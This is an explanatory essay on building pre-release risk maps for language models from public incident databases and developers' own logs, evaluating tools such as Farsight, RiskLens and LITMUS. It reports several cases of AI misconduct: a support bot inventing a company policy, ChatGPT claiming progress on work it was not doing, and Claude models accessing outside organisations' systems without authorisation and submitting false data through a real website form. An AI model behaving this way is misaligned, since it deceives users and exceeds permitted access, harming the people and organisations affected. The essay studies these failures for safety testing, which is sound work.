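# Using past harms from similar language models to identify risks before release

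## What an incident record is and how it feeds a risk map

While a company is deciding whether to release a new language model (a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write its own, like the ones behind ChatGPT), its staff test this candidate model for ways it could cause harm. They cannot test for everything, so they have to decide what to look for. One method is to start with the harms that similar earlier models have already caused. An earlier model counts as similar if it is close enough to the candidate in design, capability, access or use for its harms to be informative. The staff collect those cases, work out which of the harms the candidate could repeat, and draw up a risk map, which is a list of possible harms with the evidence for each and a priority for testing.

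### From an incident to a test

In April 2025 the programming tool Cursor began logging customers out when they switched between devices. Customers who wrote to support got a reply from "Sam", a bot that ran on a language model. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported that the reply described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to the technology site eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy. The bot had made it up, an error known as a hallucination. Word spread among programmers, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor's maker Anysphere, apologised on Reddit and said the company was looking into a bug behind the logouts.

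The public AI Incident Database records all this as *Incident 1039*, with a four-sentence description, three press reports and a handful of labels. The editors listed the developers as Anysphere and an "Unknown LLM developer" (LLM stands for large language model). A classification program chose the risk class "False or misleading information" and marked the harm as unintentional. The entry is dated 19 April 2025, the date of the Fortune article, although the trouble had started earlier that week. A reader cannot tell from the entry alone which model wrote the email, what instructions Anysphere had given it, or how many customers received the same answer.

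Suppose a developer has a candidate model and expects other companies to build support bots on it. The model behind Sam is similar in its use, but its design cannot be compared. The class "False or misleading information" is too broad to test, but the case is specific. A customer described a fault, the bot apparently had no explanation, and it offered a company rule as the explanation. The risk is that the candidate will do the same when it speaks for a company and lacks an answer.

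To test for this failure, a tester gives the candidate model the role of support agent for a fictional company, with a policy document that doesn't mention device limits, and then writes in as a customer whom the software keeps logging out. A grader, either a person or another model, labels each reply according to whether it states a rule that is not in the document. The tester repeats this many times and with other faults, such as a double charge or a missing file, since one good answer proves little. It also helps to include a control in which the document does contain a device limit, because otherwise a model that refused to state any policy would pass, even though it would be no use to the company.

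Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same answer linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The chatbot had contradicted a rule that the company did have, so another version of the test should supply a document containing the rule and check whether the candidate states it correctly.

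The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about language models than the Cursor case. The airline told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place on 11 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the software may well have been of an older type. The AI Incident Database also lists this case, as *Incident 639*, under the same risk class as Cursor's.

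### Incidents, near misses, hazards and variants

An incident is an event in which an AI system's use or behaviour contributed to harm. In a near miss, harm could have followed but did not. If a Cursor customer had read Sam's email, doubted it and checked with a human before cancelling, that would have been a near miss.

Organisations that collect AI incidents define them differently. For the AI Incident Database (AIID), *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". The editors' decision to include an event usually depends on whether somebody claims that a harm occurred, so an entry is not a finding of fault. The editors keep a separate list of "issues" for risks that nobody has yet seen turn into harm. For example, researchers found that small changes to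 a street sign can fool an image classifier, but nobody had exploited this at the time.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an "incident" as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls a potential danger a "hazard". This term is broader than "near miss" because it includes dangers where nothing has happened yet. For example, Denmark's central bank warned that AI could make cyberattacks on the financial sector worse, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed the warning as a hazard in December 2026.

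A variant is a repeat of a known incident that has the same causes, involves the same system and does similar harm. Each further email in which Sam stated the invented rule would count as a variant of Incident 1039, but the Air Canada case would not, because it involved a different company and a different system. McGregor and colleagues introduced the term because they expected generative models to repeat the same failures many times, and they hoped the inputs that caused those failures would one day serve as test data. The tester in the Cursor example lacks roughly this kind of data, namely the actual wording of the requests that triggered the failure.

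### Where the records come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020, and its founders took the idea from aviation and software security. In *When AI Systems Fail*, Partnership on AI's launch announcement, the machine-learning engineer Sean McGregor credited decades of improvements after incidents with an eightyfold fall in aviation deaths since 1970. The software precedent was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, a public list that then had more than 141,000 security flaws, each with a number that everyone can cite.

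In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly put out. Many aviation incidents would therefore be near misses in the vocabulary used here. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, identifies seven design choices. One is how far a risk must have materialised before anyone reports it. Others include who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters can stay anonymous.

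McGregor had testing in mind from the start. One example in the announcement was a system in China that publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. McGregor argued that engineers of self-driving cars must include such images in their safety tests.

An entry in the AI Incident Database (AIID) starts with a report, usually an article from the popular, trade or academic press, which anyone can submit. The editors check whether the database already covers the incident. According to the AIID, a neural network helps them by finding the most closely related incident. They add the report to the existing entry if there is one, and otherwise give the incident its own number. The editors also search for cases themselves. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo led to a search of past local press coverage,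 which produced a cluster of entries. Atherton, the lead editor, warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

The AI Incident Database held fewer than 100 incidents in November 2020 and slightly over 400 in December 2022. By mid-September 2026, the numbering on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697 for incidents and 7977 for reports. The editors added 148 of those incident numbers between May and July.

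AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later became an open public-interest resource, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. Anyone can submit a case through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check each submission against the criteria in a user guide. Reviewers accept controversies as well as harms, including cases in which secrecy about a system led to a public backlash. beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* gives an older count of more than 1,000 entries.

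The OECD's monitor needs no submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-analysis service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software labels events as incidents or hazards, and writes a summary and a justification. In the OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), the justification is that the chatbot's wrong answer directly caused a financial loss. On 2 December 2026 the monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards. This total includes warnings and forecasts, so it is not comparable with the AIID's.

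MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incident reports from the AIID. The company Arcola AI built and runs the language-model pipeline that sorts the incidents by type of risk and by severity. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, including physical harm and financial loss, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

Severity ratings are an unreliable basis for setting priorities on a risk map. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. At the time, the tracker had ten harm categories. The reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and larger disagreements count more heavily. Several language models matched or beat that low figure when the team compared them with the reviewers' later consensus. After the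 team reworded the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five of the tracker's classification schemes, but this was on the same ten incidents the team had used to improve the wording.

### Finding the relevant entries and drawing the map

A developer still has to find the entries relevant to a particular candidate model, and the obvious searches work badly. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) points out that searching by model or vendor brings up incidents from many unrelated applications and misses cases in which a different model did the same job and failed in the same way. Such a search is impossible for Sam, because nobody outside the company has identified its model. Comparing the texts of the entries is not much better. The incidents that the AIID's software lists as similar to Incident 1039 include a biased sentiment-analysis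 program, Uber cars that ran red lights, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages in 2016, but not the Air Canada case.

The company Trustible has tried comparing intended uses instead. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of what the system was for, as someone might have written it before release. It does the same for the new use. A program then converts each statement into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and ranks the incidents by how closely they match the new use. This method should identify Cursor's bot and Air Canada's chatbot as similar. Kornilova and colleagues add that finding no match does not show that there is no risk, because the database over-represents events that journalists or academics noticed.

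Three entries would be enough for a small risk map of a candidate customer support model. Two appeared earlier, and the third is Incident 1510 in Atherton's list, in which Meta's AI support bot reportedly let outsiders take over well-known Instagram accounts in 2026.

| Possible harm | Evidence | First test | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a company rule to explain a fault | Incident 1039 (Cursor) | Policy document without such a rule | High |
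| The model contradicts a rule that the company has published | Incident 639 (Air Canada) | Policy document with the rule in it | Medium |
| The model helps an outsider to take over a customer's account | Incident 1510 (Meta) | Request to change the login details on someone else's account | High, if the model can act on accounts |

These priorities are illustrative. Account takeover ranks high because a stolen account usually does more harm than a wrong answer. The harm from Air Canada's chatbot ranks lower because the chatbot may not have been a language model.

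Drawing up the map is risk identification, in which the developer decides which harms to investigate before measuring any of them. Measuring them is evaluation, for instance counting how often the candidate invents a rule in a thousand support conversations. In mitigation, the developer acts on the results. It might retrain the model, instruct it to pass unexplained faults to a human, or require companies to tell customers that they are writing to a bot. The developer may find that the candidate never causes a harm listed on the map, such as inventing a rule, but may well fail to test for a harm that was left off.

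People disagree about where a risk map should start. Some would start from the public incident record, because those harms have already reached people and outsiders can check the accounts of them. Others think a developer should start from its own deployment records (conversations, user reports, abuse cases and internal investigations), because much of what goes wrong never reaches the press. Still others would predict harms from what the candidate model can do, since a more capable model may cause harms that no earlier model could.

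## The case for starting from publicly documented harms

The simplest reason to start a risk map from the public incident record is that a harm an earlier system has caused is certainly possible, whereas an imagined harm may not be. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the paper that introduced the AIID, McGregor (2020) observed that even well-meaning developers fail to foresee what can go wrong once people use their systems. Companies also had no shared place to look up one another's failures, so they kept making the same mistakes.

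### The argument from precedent

If an earlier system caused a harm under certain conditions, a candidate model that will operate under the same conditions could cause it too, unless something known about the model would prevent it. Its developer should therefore test for that harm.

The conclusion is only that the harm could happen, not how likely or frequent it would be. That is enough for risk identification, because measurement comes later. The doubtful step is assuming that the new model will share the conditions that led to the harm, since a single incident rarely reveals which conditions were necessary. Cursor's bot may have invented its policy because it had no explanation for the logouts, because its instructions discouraged it from saying so, or because of some weakness in the unnamed model. The developer of a new model has to guess which of these conditions it will share.

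A documented case also contains details that a general category of risk lacks. One of McGregor's examples is a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. In 2020 a search of the AIID for "translate" returned 40 reports, including some about a user who was arrested after the software translated their "good morning" as "attack them". The victim was the author of the post, who may never have seen the translation, and was harmed because somebody in authority acted on it. A developer with only "translation errors" on its list of risks would probably think of confused readers instead. McGregor added that the company's risk officer would learn from the reports that nobody could yet prevent such errors altogether, but that labeling the text as a machine translation would reduce the danger.

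Incidents are also useful in arguments inside a company. A tester who warns that a support bot might make up company rules will probably be told that this is speculation, and can cite Incident 1039 in reply. McGregor expected links to database entries to be used this way, because managers who have seen a list of past harms can no longer claim ignorance. The AI Incident Database invites system architects and product developers to search it for unexpected outcomes so that they can avoid similar mistakes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which draws on seven years of the database editors' work, concludes that careful study of past incidents will make safer systems possible.

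The comparison with aviation and software security is weaker than it looks. McGregor, who founded the database, wrote that aircraft all operate in much the same well-defined setting, whereas people can apply AI to anything, so an AI database has to cover contexts and failures that nobody planned for. Kornilova and colleagues draw a similar contrast with software vulnerabilities. A flaw in code exists whether or not anyone exploits it, but a hiring model that has learned from biased records may be working exactly as trained. The harm begins when a company uses the model to choose staff, so a precedent in AI concerns both the system and how it is used.

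Two further objections are that many harms never reach the public record and that new models may not fail as old ones did. These objections limit what a developer can infer from finding no precedent, or from finding one in a much older model, but a documented harm still shows that such harm is possible.

### What developers leave out

Researchers can check the claim that incidents correct developers' blind spots by looking at the risks developers write down. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied model cards, the pages on which developers describe a model's purpose, workings and limitations. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections contained only the template's request to fill them in. After removing copies,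 the team had 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to extract the individual risks and merged near-duplicates by hand, producing a catalogue of 2,863 entries.

The team then compared developers' concerns with the MIT Risk Repository, which at the time held 967 risks from 43 published frameworks and represented researchers' views, and with the AIID, which held 869 incidents as of January 2025. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into seven categories. The table shows the five categories for which the paper reports a share from each group.

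| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of their mentions, against 27% of incidents) and technical failures and limitations (37%, against 24%), which together account for about half of the incidents. They wrote much less about malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook such harms, probably because these harms depend on what people choose to do with a model. The evidence is weaker for researchers, since malicious use made up 17%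 of their mentions, not far below its 22% share of incidents.

The 4% measures how much attention developers pay to misuse, but it is weak evidence of how often they expect it, because developers list a risk once in a model card however common it is. The comparison also counts all 37,401 risk mentions, including copies, so the text of one popular card can count many times. The AIID covers every kind of AI, and one of the paper's examples of fraud is a set of deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. A company with a text-only model therefore could not treat 15% as its own share of fraud, even if press reports were unbiased.

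The wording of the entries makes the blind spot easier to see. One developer of a text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". This describes something the model can do, but a tester would hardly know from it what to test. The Canadian case shows who would want realistic faces, whom they would deceive and what the victims would lose.

A risk map drawn only from press reports would include very few socioeconomic and environmental harms, which make up 18% of the risks in the researchers' column but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers as forward-looking here, because such harms build up slowly, are hard to trace to one system and seldom make the news.

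*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), a study of people who build products on other companies' models, used the AIID in the same way. Two researchers sorted 874 incidents by the types of failure identified earlier in the study. This let them check whether the worries developers reported in interviews and surveys matched documented failures.

### Matching by wording and by purpose

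A developer who accepts the argument still has to find the relevant precedents among well over a thousand incidents. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) automated this search for people who write prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into a particular application. These people rarely look for precedents on their own. The team interviewed ten Google employees while designing the tool. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about harms when writing a prompt.

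Farsight measures how close the user's prompt is in meaning to each of more than 3,000 reports in the AI Incident Database. It sorts the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant, using cut-offs of 0.69 and 0.75 that the team chose after an experiment with 1,000 random prompts. A symbol next to the prompt shows how many reports are in each of the two relevant groups, and clicking it opens a list of up to 30 headlines.

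The number of similar reports serves as a rough measure of the prompt's risk, but this is questionable because the AIID often holds many reports on one incident, so a single widely covered failure can count several times. Similar wording can also bring up the wrong kind of case. In the paper's example, an English teacher writes a prompt for a program that gives feedback on students' essays. The headlines that come up are about AI in education, but mostly about students using it to cheat, not teachers using it to grade.

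Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people at Google. Each participant listed possible harms of an email summariser without help, then used Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide to harms on a different task, and finally listed harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, participants who had used Farsight found 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, compared with 3.00 more for the simpler version and 0.14 fewer for the written guide. The tool seems to have taught people something that lasted at least until the next task.

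It is less clear that the incidents were the reason participants identified more harms. Both versions of Farsight also displayed possible uses and harms written by a language model, and the study did not separate the effects of the two. During the design stage, the ten employees had rated related incidents 3.3 out of 5 for helpfulness, below the 3.8 they gave to the model's harms. It is also unclear whether the additional harms mattered. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change. However, the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

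The essay example fails because a news report and a prompt are different kinds of text. The report describes a failure and often barely mentions the system's purpose, while the prompt describes a purpose and no failure. Trustible's method addresses this by first having a language model restate both as intended uses. Kornilova and colleagues trace the idea to Hypothetical Document Embeddings, a search technique in which a program rewrites a question as a plausible answer and searches with that, because answers resemble other answers more than they resemble questions. In their example, a code-completion tool that produced unlicensed code comes up as a precedent for a quite different product that also suggests code to programmers as they type.

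The method suits companies that keep product details secret, since it needs only a short statement of purpose. It also relies on the language model to infer that purpose from a press report, and the model may get it wrong. Kornilova and colleagues describe how the matching works but do not measure how often the matches are good. The developer also receives only one number per incident, with no explanation of the respect in which the two systems are alike.

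### How RiskLens scores an incident

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, a paper from November 2026, make the points of comparison explicit. Their question is transferability, that is, how far an incident in one system is evidence about the risk in another. They collected 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. GPT-4o described every incident and every product by the same eight features, choosing one value for each from a fixed list. The score of an incident for a given product is then:

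score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature and 0 otherwise, and each β is that feature's weight. The similarity between the two descriptions, s, has its own weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ, maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Because σ always rises with the total and b is the same for every incident, the order of the incidents depends only on the sum of the matched weights and the weighted text similarity.

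The researchers trained the weights on ratings from GPT-4o, which rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including contextual relevance, match of application domain and exploitability. They averaged the six ratings, rescaled the average to between 0 and 1, and adjusted the weights to bring the scores as close as possible to the ratings on 40,000 of the pairs. On the other 10,000, text similarity alone gave a mean squared error of 0.0569, the eight features alone 0.0336, and both together 0.0177. The features therefore capture something that wording misses, at least when GPT-4o's ratings are the standard.

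Suppose a small bank plans to add a support assistant, built on a language model, to its mobile app. The bank is choosing between two incidents, both invented for this example, to include on its risk map. In one, a chatbot for lawyers made up court decisions. In the other, a fraud filter in a large bank's mobile app locked honest customers out of their accounts. The chatbot incident's description is closer to the new product's, with a text similarity of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the fraud filter incident.

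| Feature | Weight | Legal chatbot | Fraud filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type (e.g. language model) | 1.178 | 1.178 | – |
| Application domain (e.g. finance) | 1.058 | – | 1.058 |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | – | – |
| Deployment setting (e.g. mobile app) | 0.859 | – | 0.859 |
| Output type (e.g. generated text) | 0.762 | 0.762 | – |
| Target user group (e.g. general public) | 0.650 | – | 0.650 |
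| Model class (e.g. transformer) | 0.632 | – | – |
| Interaction modality (e.g. text) | 0.489 | 0.489 | – |
| Text similarity | 0.503 × s | 0.302 | 0.151 |
| **Sum** | | **2.731** | **2.718** |

The legal chatbot scores 0.013 higher than the fraud filter. It would have scored lower if its text similarity had been 0.57 instead of 0.6. For practical purposes, the two incidents are equally informative under the formula.

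These cases are not equally informative about the bank's assistant. The legal chatbot wrote a plausible answer when it had no true one, and the assistant could easily do the same when a customer asks about a fee. The fraud filter presumably flagged too many ordinary payments as suspicious. The assistant doesn't assess payments, so it cannot fail that way, but the case still shows what happens to people who lose access to their money. It would be much more relevant if the assistant could freeze accounts. None of the eight features records the cause of the failure, so their sum cannot reflect these differences. A developer who uses such a ranking should record the cause of each failure separately and ask whether the candidate shares it.

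Tang and colleagues came to a similar view after watching people use the system, and added 13 features, including the failure mechanism. Its learned weight is only 0.356, the tenth highest of the 21. Retraining also lowered the weights of most of the original features. With the new weights and the same text similarities, the legal chatbot scores 1.87 and the fraud filter 2.28. A match on failure mechanism would raise the chatbot to 2.22, still below the fraud filter unless other new features favoured it. A more basic difficulty is that an incident has a known or suspected cause, but an unreleased product has not failed yet. To compare the two, somebody has to guess how the product will fail, which is what the developer hoped to learn from the incidents.

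### How well RiskLens performs

The researchers tested the original eight-feature version of RiskLens on 50 products that had not appeared in training. For each product, they compared the five incidents that RiskLens ranked highest with the five that a program ranked highest on text similarity alone. GPT-4o judged which incident in each pair was more relevant to the product's risks, without being told which method had chosen each one. It picked the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%).

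For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the text-based program suggested one in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge. The features RiskLens matches do not always help. For Out Of The Blue, a business analytics product, GPT-4o preferred the text-based suggestion, an insurance case in which the company naviHealth used AI to cut off patients' care. Out Of The Blue and naviHealth's AI both support consequential decisions, and this similarity matters more than the features RiskLens matched.

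The ranking also performed well on newer products. The researchers applied the model, trained on data up to October 2024, to 150 products from the following twenty months and compared only the top suggestion for each. RiskLens won 128 of the 150 comparisons (85.3%). This is a fairly demanding test of the feature list because the market had changed. Autonomous agents, for instance, had grown from 1.0% of products to 18.0%.

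However, GPT-4o judged all these wins, and it had also filled in the features and supplied the ratings used to train RiskLens. One of the six qualities it rated was how well the application domains matched, so application domain unsurprisingly received the second-highest weight. The text-based program was not trained on GPT-4o's ratings. Part of the 86.2% may therefore reflect only RiskLens's training to imitate GPT-4o.

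Tang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgments against human ones. One of them judged 50 of the pairs by the same criteria, and another verified the answers. Their answers matched GPT-4o's on 86% of these pairs, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71. This is somewhat reassuring, because even if the same rate of disagreement held for all 246 comparisons and every disagreement had wrongly favoured RiskLens, RiskLens would still have won about 72% of them. But the sample is small, and the people who checked GPT-4o had also built RiskLens.

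The 13 additional features came from a study with 21 participants, mainly graduate students and researchers with some experience of AI. Each wrote a plan for assessing the risks of a product, explored the incidents that RiskLens suggested, and revised the plan. Several of their comments were about circumstances that the eight features did not cover. One participant pointed out that a privacy case would hardly apply to a company that had already obtained its users' informed consent. Others asked about national laws and about children and other vulnerable users.

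With the new features, the system won 224 of 245 comparisons against the text-based program, or 91.4%. This percentage can't be compared directly with the earlier one, which was five points lower, because the researchers had also rewritten the judge's criteria to take account of the participants' concerns. The new criteria covered the kinds of things that the new features describe.

The participants rated their revised plans higher than their first ones on all 11 measures, including clarity and completeness, but the study had no control group. People who spend an hour or more thinking about a product's risks would probably be happier with their second plan whatever they had read, and the researchers say they cannot attribute the change to the recommendations alone.

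### Checking one risk at a time

RiskLens starts with a product and looks for incidents, while *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026), also from November, checks whether a given type of risk applies to a product. The program, developed at IBM Research, first forms a sentence such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice-command system". A language model breaks the sentence into smaller claims about parts of the system. The program then searches the web for each claim and uses the results to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. If the evidence supports more than half of the claims, LITMUS counts the risk as relevant, and it lists its sources for a human to review.

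To test it, the team needed cases with known answers. For the positive cases, they took 200 AIID incidents and had a language model rewrite each as a neutral description of the system before anything had gone wrong, much as Trustible does. The correct answer was the risk that had materialised. No database records risks that do not apply, so the team had ChatGPT invent 120 negative cases, five for each of the 24 risk types in MIT's taxonomy. One pairs environmental harm with a spell-checker that works offline from a fixed dictionary.

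LITMUS recognised 196 of the 200 real risks and raised 33 false alarms on the 120 invented cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real risks found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.91 out of 1. A program that answered "yes" every time would score 0.77 on the same data, so 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly higher, at 0.92, on the same questions without a web search.

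LITMUS outperformed GPT-OSS-120B when the team reversed the wording and asked the systems to assess the claim that something is *not* a risk. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flagged 55 of the 120 harmless cases as risks and its score fell to 0.87, while LITMUS stayed at 0.91. Tirupathi and colleagues take this as evidence that LITMUS is insensitive to wording, but the kinds of errors it made changed. Its false alarms fell from 33 to 11 and its missed risks rose from 4 to 23. Missed risks are worse in a risk map, because a developer won't test for a risk they have missed.

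The better argument for LITMUS is that readers can check its evidence. When the team examined 75 citations that GPT-OSS-120B gave to support its answers, fewer than one in five had the correct author, year, venue and link. Three experts also reviewed 50 of LITMUS's findings. LITMUS matched their majority view on 88.4% of the questions, although two experts agreed with each other only 72% of the time on average.

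One of LITMUS's mistakes involved Zillow, a property company that closed its Offers division because its software had predicted house prices inaccurately. The AIID records the incident as a lack of capability or robustness, but the rewriting left only a model that forecasts house prices. LITMUS searched for evidence, found articles about highly accurate forecasting models, and decided that the sources contradicted the risk. By the argument from precedent, this is clearly wrong, because a model can fail even if others forecast well. One well-documented failure should outweigh any number of success stories when the question is whether a failure can happen.

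LITMUS is also weak on risks that nobody has written about yet. It returns the same negative verdict when the evidence is against a risk and when it finds no evidence either way. Tirupathi and colleagues advise readers to treat the second case as a gap in the evidence and to have experts think about new hazards separately.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, combines incidents with the model cards described above. It searches for the cards of similar models and for related cases among 649 AIID incidents. GPT-4o then rewrites the results as short statements of risk and links them to likely uses. A risk ranks higher if it applies to more of these uses, and higher still if it comes from an incident. For example, the disclosure of personal data, which came from an incident, ranks above the repetition of biases in the training data, which came from a model card.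 This ranking applies the argument from precedent, but crudely, since a single minor incident is enough to move a risk up the list.

When RiskRAG searched the five most similar model cards, it recovered 71% of the risks that developers had listed on 215 popular cards, but only 34% of its suggestions matched a listed risk. The 34% may understate the quality of its suggestions, because Rao and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded models and found that most of the extra risks were relevant but missing from the cards. If the cards are incomplete, though, the 71% is also a poor measure, because recovering risks that developers already list doesn't show that RiskRAG can find the ones they miss. In a separate study, 74% of 50 developers preferred RiskRAG's report to an ordinary card when they had to argue for using a model in recruitment.

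### Relevance and later harm

In each of these evaluations, a person or a model judges whether a risk or incident seems relevant to a product, but nobody follows the product to see whether the harm occurs. LITMUS comes closest to testing against real outcomes, because its 200 positive cases are harms that happened. However, its web search covers articles published after the incidents, possibly including some about the incidents themselves. Developers could not have read those articles before release.

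To test prediction, the researchers would freeze the incident record on a certain date, rank its incidents for products launched after that date, and wait to see what harms those products cause. If the method works, those harms should resemble the top-ranked incidents more than the lower-ranked ones. Tang and colleagues had data that would suit such a test, with 755 products and 1,688 incidents from November 2024 to June 2026, but they used the later products only to repeat the comparison of relevance.

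Even so, such a test would be hard to interpret. Few products announced on Product Hunt attract a journalist's attention, so a product without a reported incident may still have done harm. A company that takes a precedent seriously may also fix the fault before release, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

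## The case for using a developer's own deployment records

A developer's deployment records may show harms that journalists never reported. Some people would start the risk map with these records because they think the most informative history is private. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use, however much its developer has tested it.

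OpenAI staff began using an unreleased model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. They used it only inside the company, on a small scale and under monitoring. In a passage quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI says it saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations "had not captured".

### What the records contain

Anysphere could presumably look up most of what the public entry on the Cursor incident leaves out. With the bot's original instructions and the customer's exact words, a tester could repeat the conversation with a candidate model instead of making up a similar one. The logs would also include conversations in which customers asked about the logouts and got an honest answer, so the company could work out how often the bot invented a rule.

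Anthropic made a count of this kind in July 2026, when it disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's more exact figure of six runs, or about 4 in 100,000. Readers can calculate that rate only because the total number of runs is known. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, so those cases might never have become known without the company's own review.

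However, the usefulness of an incident count depends on which runs it is divided by. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all the incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a setup error had left Claude connected to the internet. To learn how Claude behaves with a connection it should not have, Anthropic would have to divide the number of incidents by the number of runs with such a connection, which would probably give a higher rate than dividing by all runs.

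Full records also help a developer investigate the cause of a harm, because it can edit a transcript and test how a model responds, which it couldn't do from a press report. The instructions in these tests told Claude that it was in a simulation, which might explain why it attacked real systems. To check this, Anthropic edited the transcript of one case to make it clearer that the situation was real, and tested Claude Mythos 5 on it. The model still took offensive actions, so the false instructions don't fully explain the attacks, and a candidate model with correct instructions might fail in the same way.

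Each kind of record adds different information to a risk map. User reports describe failures that someone noticed and objected to, and can usually be traced to the original conversation. Abuse investigations cover people who set out to do harm, including what they asked for and what the model gave them. Developers neglected such deliberate misuse in the model cards that Rao and colleagues studied. Logged conversations contain failures that nobody reported. Internal incident reviews take the most work to produce, but they are the most likely to establish a cause.

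| Record | Example | Entry on the risk map | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| User report | A user's data disappears after running a spreadsheet macro that ChatGPT wrote | The model deletes data when a request is ambiguous | Unclear requests to delete part of a table |
| Abuse investigation | A user has ChatGPT polish pleas to another person for a gift card | The model helps with a scam | Requests for money with signs of deception |
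| Logged conversation | ChatGPT promises to work in the background and invents progress | The model claims to be doing work that it cannot do | Tasks too long for a single reply |
| Internal incident review | Claude sends false information through a form on a real website | The model takes real actions that nobody intended | A sensitive form on a mock website |

The first three cases come from Sheahan's post. OpenAI found all three in logged conversations, but cases like the first two could just as well reach a developer through a complaint or an abuse team. The fourth is one of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026.

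### Mining conversations for unknown failures

Searching logs for a known failure is fairly easy, because the developer can describe what it is looking for. Sheahan's method is for failures that nobody has thought of yet. It relies on the idea that people react, consciously or not, when a model fails to help them.

OpenAI starts with past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. A reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, picks out the conversations in which the user's mood worsens. The user may complain openly or only change tone slightly.

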